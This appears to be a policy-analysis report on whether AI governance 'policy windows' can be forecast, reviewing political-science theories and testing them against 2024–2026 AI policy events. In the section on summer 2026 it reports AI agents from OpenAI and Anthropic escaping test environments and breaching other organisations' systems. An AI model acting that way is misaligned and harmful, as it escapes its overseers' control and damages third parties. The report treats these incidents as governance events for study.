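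The policy window of 2022 opened when generative AI became popular late that year. According to Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, people who had worked intensively on AI policy in the European Union for years were "largely blindsided" by this. Kingdon's defenders can reply that advocates who have a proposal ready do not need to know when a window will open. Preparing a proposal is sensible for people who cannot forecast a window, but it does not help them forecast one.

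### What three reviews found about testing

If researchers had often tested the multiple streams framework, a forecaster could use their results. Three reviews suggest that they seldom have.

Jones and colleagues (2016) found 1,933 publications from 2000 to 2013 that cited the framework, of which 311 applied it. Only 39 of the 311 stated clear hypotheses, and about a third discussed all five main concepts (the three streams, windows and entrepreneurs). Jones and colleagues complained, in a passage quoted by DeLeo and colleagues, that researchers used the same words but did not "all share the same definition of concepts". Without shared definitions, it is hard to work out how often windows lead to change. If one researcher counts every election as a window and another counts only elections that brought in a sympathetic minister, their cases can't be combined.

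Cairney and Jones (2016) examined 41 articles more closely, mostly from a list Zahariadis compiled to illustrate research using the framework. They treated these as a best case, yet only three stated and tested hypotheses. Only eight were about international policymaking, seven on the EU and one on the UN, so the articles offered almost no evidence about summits of independent states. Cairney and Jones also mention a study of China in which a proposal's technical infeasibility helped bring about change. A forecaster who followed Kingdon and treated feasibility as a good sign would have been wrong in that case.

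DeLeo and colleagues updated the count for 2014 to 2022 and found 3,459 articles that cited the framework, of which 334 applied it. The yearly number of applications rose from 19 to 59. The share of articles that applied the framework was just under 10%, compared with 16% in the earlier review, but this does not show that researchers had become less likely to apply it, because DeLeo and colleagues counted an article only if its abstract said that it applied, tested or examined the framework. More importantly, applying the framework does not necessarily test it. Only 73 of the 334 articles used it alongside another theory of the policy process, and without a rival theory it is hard to say whether the framework explained a case better than another theory would have.

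Most of these studies also concern reforms that happened, so they cannot show how often a window closes without reform. Cairney and Jones's sample includes studies of Burkina Faso and India in which the streams did not join, but such studies are rare.

Users of the framework accept much of this criticism. At a 2024 roundtable in Dublin, they called for more tests of existing hypotheses and more standard definitions and measurements, according to a conference panel description from IPPA, an international association for public policy research. Such tests are possible because Herweg and colleagues have stated hypotheses that evidence could disprove.

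### Windows that open on schedule

The best evidence for forecasting comes from Howlett's *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows* (1998), one of the three articles that tested hypotheses. It distinguished four types of window in Kingdon's work and predicted that the most institutionalised types would be the most common. This report adds the AI examples in the last column of the table.

| Type | How it opens | Evidence from Canada | Possible AI example |
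|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | A scheduled event, such as an election or budget | Found for all six subjects | A planned summit |
| Discretionary | A politician decides to raise an issue | Found for capital punishment, weaker for drugs | Sunak's decision to hold a summit |
| Spillover | An issue enters a window that is open for a related one | Strong for Indigenous and constitutional affairs, weak for acid rain and nuclear power | AI comes up in talks on nuclear weapons |
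| Random | An accident or crisis | None found | A serious AI accident |

Howlett counted how often six subjects came up in the Canadian Parliament in 183 periods of 30 days between 1977 and 1992. He compared these counts with press coverage, crime and unemployment, and with the dates of elections, budgets, meetings of the federal and provincial leaders, and throne speeches, in which the government announces its plans. Mentions of all six subjects were linked to throne speeches, and mentions of five to budgets. Parliament also discussed the six subjects more in the months before an election and just after it.

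These links were weak, so the calendar gives a forecaster only a little information. The strongest correlation with a scheduled event was 0.27, between mentions of the constitution and the leaders' meetings. Squaring it gives about 0.07, so the meetings account for roughly 7% of the variation in how often the constitution came up.

The finding about random windows is more doubtful. Howlett looked for regular cycles in the mentions, which purely random attention would not have, and found them in all six subjects. But Parliament's regular breaks could produce cycles in almost any subject. The test could also easily miss a single window opened by accident in fifteen years, because one such window would not remove those cycles.

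Soroka (1999), in *Policy Agenda-Setting Theory Revisited*, argued that the study had major flaws in its data, statistics and interpretation of Kingdon. Howlett (1999) replied in the same journal. The dispute is a reason not to rely on the exact correlations, though it is still plausible that legislatures take up more subjects on scheduled occasions.

Even if Howlett is right, the study supports only the first of the three claims, because it counts mentions rather than laws. He notes that earlier research on public spending and employment had found little sign of regular political cycles. Subjects may therefore reach the agenda on schedule but disappear before anyone acts.

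### Why governments act on an anniversary

Manulak's study of UN environmental institutions goes further, because it concerns change in the institutions themselves. Its main puzzle is the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Governments had known about the weaknesses of these institutions for years, and the main proposals had been prominent since at least 1987, when a UN commission led by Gro Harlem Brundtland published them. Governments met in 1992 because it was twenty years since the first big UN environment conference, in Stockholm.

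Manulak attributes the delay to the preparation that negotiating requires. Before a government can bargain seriously, its officials have to study the options, settle disputes between ministries and get instructions from the cabinet. This work is wasted if other governments have not done the same. Each government therefore waits until it expects the others to act, even if all of them would gain from a change.

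Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them take part, and a hunter who doubts the others will hunt a hare instead. A conspicuous date helps because everyone can see that everyone else is preparing for it. Manulak calls such a date a "Temporal Focal Point" and argues that major change needs both a shared date and a good reason to change.

| Occasion | Good reason to change? | Shared date for action? | Result |
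|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm conference, 1972 | Yes | Yes | A new UN Environment Programme |
| Nairobi conference, 1982 | No | Yes | No major change |
| UN debate on the Brundtland report, 1987 | Yes | No | No major change |
| Rio conference, 1992 | Yes | Yes | Three conventions and a new UN commission |
| Johannesburg summit, 2002 | Yes | No | No major change |
| Second Rio conference, 2012 | Yes | Yes | A stronger Environment Programme and a process for setting development goals |

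The comparison between 1987 and 1992 is the most persuasive, because in Manulak's account the problems and proposals were much the same and the date was the main difference. Manulak also studies failures, which makes this better evidence than a study of Rio alone. One objection is that the Cold War ended between the two dates, which made many kinds of UN cooperation easier. Manulak also finds that more than a third of the UN's global environmental treaties date from two bursts of two years each, in the early 1970s and early 1990s. That pattern fits the theory, but a general rise in public concern about the environment in both periods could also explain it.

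The 2002 Johannesburg summit is the difficult case for forecasters. It came ten years after Rio, just as the Nairobi conference came ten years after Stockholm. Manulak counts Nairobi but not Johannesburg as a focal point, so no one in 2001 could have predicted from the calendar alone which kind of summit was coming. The classification of later summits is also less certain. Manulak could use diplomatic archives for the period up to 1992, but many archives stay closed for thirty years, so the account of later summits relies mainly on their outcomes. If researchers infer from a summit's failure that governments had not agreed on a date for action, they are again identifying the window by its result.

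Forecasters could avoid this by looking for the preparations that Manulak describes. Months before a summit, they could check whether governments have set up task forces, given their negotiators instructions or exchanged detailed drafts. The attendance of senior politicians is another clue. Manulak mentions that Henry Kissinger, when he was US secretary of state, joined negotiations only if he thought they had a better than 80% chance of success.

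AI summits only partly meet Manulak's criteria for a focal point, which should be conspicuous, unique and definite. They attract attention and have definite dates, but they are not unique, so a government that dislikes the terms at one can wait a year or so for the next.

### What a forecast has to contain

Schiff calls his chapter an exercise in "policy forecasting". It sets out five open questions about AI governance, such as how centralised it will be, and compares AI with four existing systems: aviation safety, climate policy, organic food and open-source software. This can help people think about what may happen, but nobody can say whether a set of possible futures was right unless it comes with dates and probabilities.

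A forecast can be proved wrong only if it defines the predicted event in advance and sets a date. "A window for AI cooperation will open soon" does neither. A better forecast would be "By 31 December 2027, the United States and China will both have signed a treaty that limits the training or release of frontier AI models." Two people who disagree about policy windows could still agree on whether this had happened.

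The forecaster then needs a base rate, which is how often the outcome has occurred in similar cases. The rate depends heavily on how the outcome is defined. Three of the five big environmental conferences in the table led to major institutional change, a base rate of 60%. If only treaties that came directly out of the conference count, Rio is the one clear success, and the rate falls to 20%. The closest comparison is the four AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi, none of which produced a binding agreement, so their rate is zero. Four cases are too few to show that the real chance is zero, but they are a good reason to start well below 60%.

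### How to score a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast of an agreement | Score if there is no agreement | Score if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| 5% | (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025 | (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 |

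If no agreement comes, the forecaster who said 5% scores far better. But one such result proves little. If the true chance was 60%, the forecaster who said 5% was badly wrong but still had a 40% chance of getting the better score. Over ten independent forecasts of this kind, the worse forecaster's chance of having the better average score falls to about 5%, and over twenty it falls below 1%. A single failed summit likewise cannot refute the multiple streams framework, because its core claim, in Hemesath's summary, is only about what makes change "more probable".

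A forecaster can also score well by knowing only that treaties are rare. If governments reach one agreement in twenty years, a forecaster who says 5% every year gets an average score of 0.048, where lower is better. A second forecaster uses window theory and says 30% in the five years when a window seems to be open and 1% in the other fifteen. The second forecaster's average is 0.043 if the agreement comes in one of those five years, slightly better than the first, but 0.072 if it comes in any other year, which is much worse. Window theory is useful for forecasting only if forecasts based on it regularly score better than the constant 5%.

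Testing whether policy windows can be forecast would take decades using AI treaties alone. The yearly results would not be independent, since a government that rejects a treaty one year will probably reject it the next. Researchers could make faster progress by forecasting narrower outcomes before every summit, such as whether the United States will sign the final text or whether the text will mention catastrophic risk. They could also include summits on other technologies, although the more cases they add, the less those cases will resemble AI.

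## What the theories predicted for 2024 to 2026, and what happened

Nobody seems to have written down at the end of 2023 what each theory implied for the next three years. The predictions below are therefore reconstructions, and hindsight may have biased them toward what actually happened. But Kingdon and Birkland published the general claims behind them decades ago.

- *Multiple streams.* Progress on AI safety stalls when governments change, because the leaders who sponsored the proposals leave office. Steady progress under leaders who had opposed those proposals would count against this.
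- *Punctuated equilibrium.* The institutions that governments created in 2023 outlast the attention that produced them. The prediction fails if governments close them once leaders lose interest.
- *Focusing events.* Interest fades until a sudden, harmful incident revives it. A revival without an incident would count against this, as would a serious incident that changed nothing.
- *State interests.* Cooperation follows the priorities of the United States and China. Evidence against it would be an agreement that cost either country something it valued.

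The multiple streams prediction is the most open to dispute, because Kingdon thought a new government could open a window as well as close one. Before the 2024 British election, an analyst could have used his theory to predict that a Labour victory would bring binding rules.

| Date | Event | Result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Labour takes office in Britain | No binding rule on frontier AI, despite a promise | National |
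| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's executive order | Loss of a binding rule | National |
| 2025 | Britain and the United States rename their AI institutes | Both bodies continue with altered missions | National |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump orders a vetting scheme for new models | Binding on agencies, voluntary for developers | National |
| 12 June 2026 | US export controls force Anthropic to withdraw two models | Binding on one company, until 1 July | National |
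| Summer 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that AI agents hacked other organisations | Attention | International |
| September 2026 | The United States and China agree on a dialogue and an incident channel | Declaration | International |
| September 2026 | Six companies sign a White House accord | Voluntary commitments, with dates added in December | National |
| October 2026 | The European Commission questions both companies | Use of an existing binding rule | International, within the EU |
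| November 2026 | A Chinese Communist Party journal warns of a threat to human survival | Attention | National |
| November 2026 | The United States further limits China's access to AI chips | Binding rule | National |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi agree that humans should take part in military AI decisions | Declaration | International |

Apart from the EU's law, every binding measure in the table came from one government acting alone.

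### Two changes of government

Britain's record only partly supports the stalling prediction. The new Labour government did not deliver the binding rules it had promised, but by December 2024 it had mostly kept the Conservatives' commitments on safety, according to Tech Policy Press.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He didn't need Congress to do this, and the revocation removed the main binding rule on AI safety in the country where the leading AI companies are based. The change of party probably mattered more than the change of president, since a Democratic successor would have had little reason to revoke the order.

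Trump then reversed direction, signing an order on 2 June 2026 that allows the government to vet the most advanced models for national security risks before release. He had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he feared a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The order directs agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and to decide which models are advanced enough to need review. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to a clause quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

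A legal commentary on Mondaq attributes this revival to the emergence of more capable frontier models. *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, published by PPC Land, reports that one of them, Anthropic's Mythos, had caused concern in Washington and Brussels since its launch in April. In Kingdon's terms, the window opened in the problem stream while the same leader stayed in office.

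The form of the order also fits his account. PPC Land notes that the scheme closely resembles the requirement Trump had abolished, except that it is voluntary. Under Biden, specialists had developed a form of government review, and the idea was still available when a problem appeared about fifteen months after the revocation. The resemblance alone doesn't prove that Trump's officials borrowed the design, but they clearly didn't have to invent the idea.

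On 12 June the Commerce Department went further and used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an analysis published by Lawfare in October 2026, calls the result a licensing system in practice. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive had urged Congress to introduce licensing, but Congress declined. The administration came close to licensing using existing powers, ten days after signing an order that ruled out a formal licensing requirement.

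### Institutions that outlived the attention

The AI safety institutes survived the decline in attention to safety. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* reports that safety had lost its central place at the summits by early 2025, and that the Paris programme included no follow-up from companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. An article in Lawfare describes a similar change in the G7, whose texts put less emphasis on safety concerns and more on prosperity. Britain continued to invest in its institute, and the American one continued under a new name.

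This prediction was easy to get right, because most public bodies survive a few years of neglect. They have staff, budgets and ministers who would have to explain a closure. A comparison within the United States is more informative. Biden's order and the American institute dated from the same week in 2023, but the order was revoked in January 2025 and the institute survived.

Whether the American institute survived in a meaningful sense depends on its purpose. It still gives the government people who can examine advanced models, even though attention has faded. Much of its role in international cooperation on the dangers discussed at Bletchley Park did not last. Its new name omits safety, and it took no part in later rounds of the international network's joint tests. Punctuated equilibrium theory is consistent with both results, because it predicts that a new policy image will change what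 an institution does. That makes its prediction of survival hard to disprove, since survival with any mission would count.

### The escapes of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both incidents involved AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes both incidents.

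These incidents fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than the release of ChatGPT did. They were sudden and, as far as the public knew, rare. They did harm, because the agents entered other organisations' systems without permission, and they suggested that more capable agents might do greater harm. The harm was concentrated on a few named or countable victims.

The breaches that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed fit less well with Birkland's condition that everyone learns of an event at once. Because the companies disclosed the breaches themselves, they presumably knew first and had some control over the timing and wording. An oil company, by contrast, cannot choose when people notice oil on a beach. The breaches also gave the public little to see, as was true of the Three Mile Island accident.

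The order of events counts against a simple version of the prediction. Trump signed his vetting order in June, and OpenAI didn't disclose its breach until July, so the disclosures cannot have caused Washington's renewed interest in extreme risk. New models had already revived it, as one would expect if AI progress affects governments the way a worsening indicator does. But not every new model had this effect, since models also improved during 2024 and 2025 while official interest in extreme risk declined. A model probably has to show an ability that officials recognise as dangerous, such as hacking.

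The White House accord came after the incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) The timing is weak evidence that the incidents led to the accord, because the administration had turned to the subject before anyone disclosed an escape, although such measures would be a natural response to agents that escape from tests.

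The September accord set no dates. In December the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of the month. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet its December obligation by hiring an auditor who reports years later. When the companies signed, Washington was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

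In Europe, the incidents led directly to a regulatory response. In October, the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the incidents. It had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

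No new European rule followed the incidents. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a date unrelated to the breaches. The incidents gave officials an occasion to use a law they already had. This matches Birkland's finding that governments often respond to an event with whatever measures are available, so the European response depended on what legislators had done years before.

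The AI Act may not apply, though, because it exempts research and both breaches happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute this reading. Trump's vetting scheme has a similar gap, because it covers the weeks before a release, but an agent can escape earlier, during testing.

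### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations in September 2026, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Xi then visited Washington, where the two governments agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. Some compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz observes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what either side would have to report.

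The US and Chinese governments both confirmed the AI safety channel, but their summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, soon wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance," as quoted in Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The United States had also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

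Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had ambitious plans for the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, including sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is one participant's account of his own side's achievement. Trump told NBC that the two leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

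The interest account explains these terms well. An alert about an escaped agent could protect both countries, and neither has to give up models or chips, or restrict its companies, to receive one. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States used a binding rule to tighten its limits on China's access to advanced chips, but it left its promise to cooperate with China undefined.

The account is weaker on timing, as it was in 2023. In February 2025 Vice President Vance treated safety as a hindrance in the AI race, yet nineteen months later his government wanted a safety channel with its main rival. The two countries were still rivals, so something else must have changed the American calculation. A defender of the account can plausibly say that models able to hack made an accident more harmful for everyone, but that explanation relies on a new problem reaching leaders' attention,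 just as the multiple streams account does.

China's priorities are harder to observe. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi, speaking in Shenzhen, called for AI to stay under human control. The same month, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival.

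The essay could reflect real alarm among Chinese leaders, or it could support their claim to a larger role in governing AI. The best-known escapes of 2026 came from American companies, so the journal could discuss loss of control without admitting a Chinese failure. New limits on Chinese developers would be better evidence of alarm than an essay that requires no sacrifice from the party.

### Verdicts

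The table also includes two accounts from 2023 with fairly clear implications for these years. Securitisation theory implied that governments would take exceptional measures once leaders described AI as a threat. The company account implied that leading developers would face only rules they could accept.

| Account | Prediction | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple streams | Progress stalls when governments change | A binding rule disappeared in the United States. Britain kept its institute but passed no law. Washington acted again in 2026 under the same president | Right about the United States, half right about Britain |
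| Punctuated equilibrium | New institutions outlast attention | The institutes survived with altered missions | Right, but easy to get right |
| Focusing events | A harmful incident revives action | Washington acted before the known incidents. The EU used an existing law after them | Wrong about the first revival, right about Europe |
| State interests | Cooperation follows American and Chinese priorities | The two countries agreed on low-cost measures and continued to compete over chips | Right about the terms, weak on the timing |
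| Securitisation | Threat language leads to exceptional measures | Washington planned classified tests and used export controls against an American company | Partly right, though the controls lasted less than three weeks |
| Company influence | Developers face only acceptable rules | The accord is voluntary, but Anthropic had to withdraw models and the EU may impose fines | Right until June 2026, doubtful since |

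Only the focusing event prediction clearly failed in part. The dates of the June order and the July disclosure cannot be reinterpreted to fit it. The other predictions were loose enough to fit most outcomes. For example, the verdict on state interests would have been much the same if the United States and China had agreed on nothing.

In December 2024, Anton Leicht, a doctoral researcher who also works at the AI policy think tank KIRA, made an explicit claim about these years in Tech Policy Press. He wrote that medium-scale harms would presumably come before dangerous AI and would raise awareness anyway, and he drew a conclusion from this about how advocates should have used the earlier window. The breaches of 2026 were roughly the kind of harm he described.

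### Whether advocates acted too early

Leicht argued that advocates used the policy window of 2022 to seek binding rules before the dangers were tangible, when they should have concentrated on building institutions. He also argued that this early campaign might make later rules harder to achieve.

To justify strict rules on future technology, advocates had to describe vivid dangers. They usually added careful qualifications, but busy politicians forgot them. Some politicians came to believe that AI would soon help people create pathogens. When evidence then suggested that the current biological risk was limited, the advocates lost credibility that they would need for later warnings. Early rules also impose paperwork immediately, while their benefit is preventing a disaster that may never happen anyway, so few voters notice any improvement.

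The other is opposition, since a failed bill can leave its opponents better organised than before. Leicht's example is SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of advanced models. Smaller companies and academics who favoured open models joined forces against it, and largely kept opposing it even after its sponsors made concessions. He expected them to regroup quickly when anyone proposed another such law. In Europe, safety advocates wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose models, but they had to help rescue the whole bill and so became associated with its less popular parts.

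In his view, national institutes avoided most of these drawbacks. They met little resistance when governments founded them, and they could build expertise and a reputation that would give them influence when the next window opened.

Events soon supported part of this. Leicht had warned that Biden's order was at risk, and Trump revoked it seven weeks later, while the institutes survived. The 2026 window also opened when the danger was easier to demonstrate, and even a president hostile to regulation accepted some vetting. But politics still affected the American institute. Leicht had anticipated this too, and attributed it to the institute's ties to Biden's contested order.

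One argument against Leicht is that governments may have limited time to act. *Why we should regulate AI before deployment*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that states should intervene before companies develop dangerous systems, because a system may change in new surroundings and make earlier safety tests less relevant. OpenAI's *AI policy window* argues that the window is closing and that policymakers must establish lasting safeguards before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it. *Radical Optionality* presents the timing as a dilemma, since governments may lock in bad rules if they act early but lose their chance if they wait.

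An example with invented figures shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that pushing for a law in the first window has a 10% chance of success, and that a failed push mobilises opponents, which lowers the chance of success in a second window from 40% to 25%. Let *q* be the chance that a second window opens before it is too late.

- Pushing early succeeds with a probability of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.25 × *q*.
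- Waiting succeeds with a probability of 0.40 × *q*.

The two are equal when *q* is about 0.57. Advocates should therefore wait if they think another window is likely to open in time, but push at once if they fear a sudden jump in capabilities. Leicht accepts that his argument is less persuasive if AI advances in jumps that leave no time for warnings, and he says that advocates who believed 2023 was their only chance should have pushed harder. A second window did open in 2026, but advocates could not have known that in 2023.

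Waiting for a shock has its own risks. Leicht has since published "Against Wake-Up Calls" in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, on the premise that nobody is prepared for the large AI impacts that might soon reshape policy. A shock may also draw attention to the wrong danger. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay whose author runs a think tank and admits to a conflict of interest, argues that the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model opened a brief window while policymakers were still worried about the wrong risks. The June order gives this some support, since the tests it requires are about cyber capabilities.

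The AI Act is the best evidence against Leicht's advice. Legislators adopted it before any agent had escaped from a laboratory, and it included the rules on general-purpose models that safety advocates had wanted. When agents did escape, the Commission could demand answers and threaten fines, which an institute that can only test models cannot do. But if the exemption for research stops the Commission from enforcing the rules, the Act will support Leicht's warning about writing rules for technology that does not yet exist.
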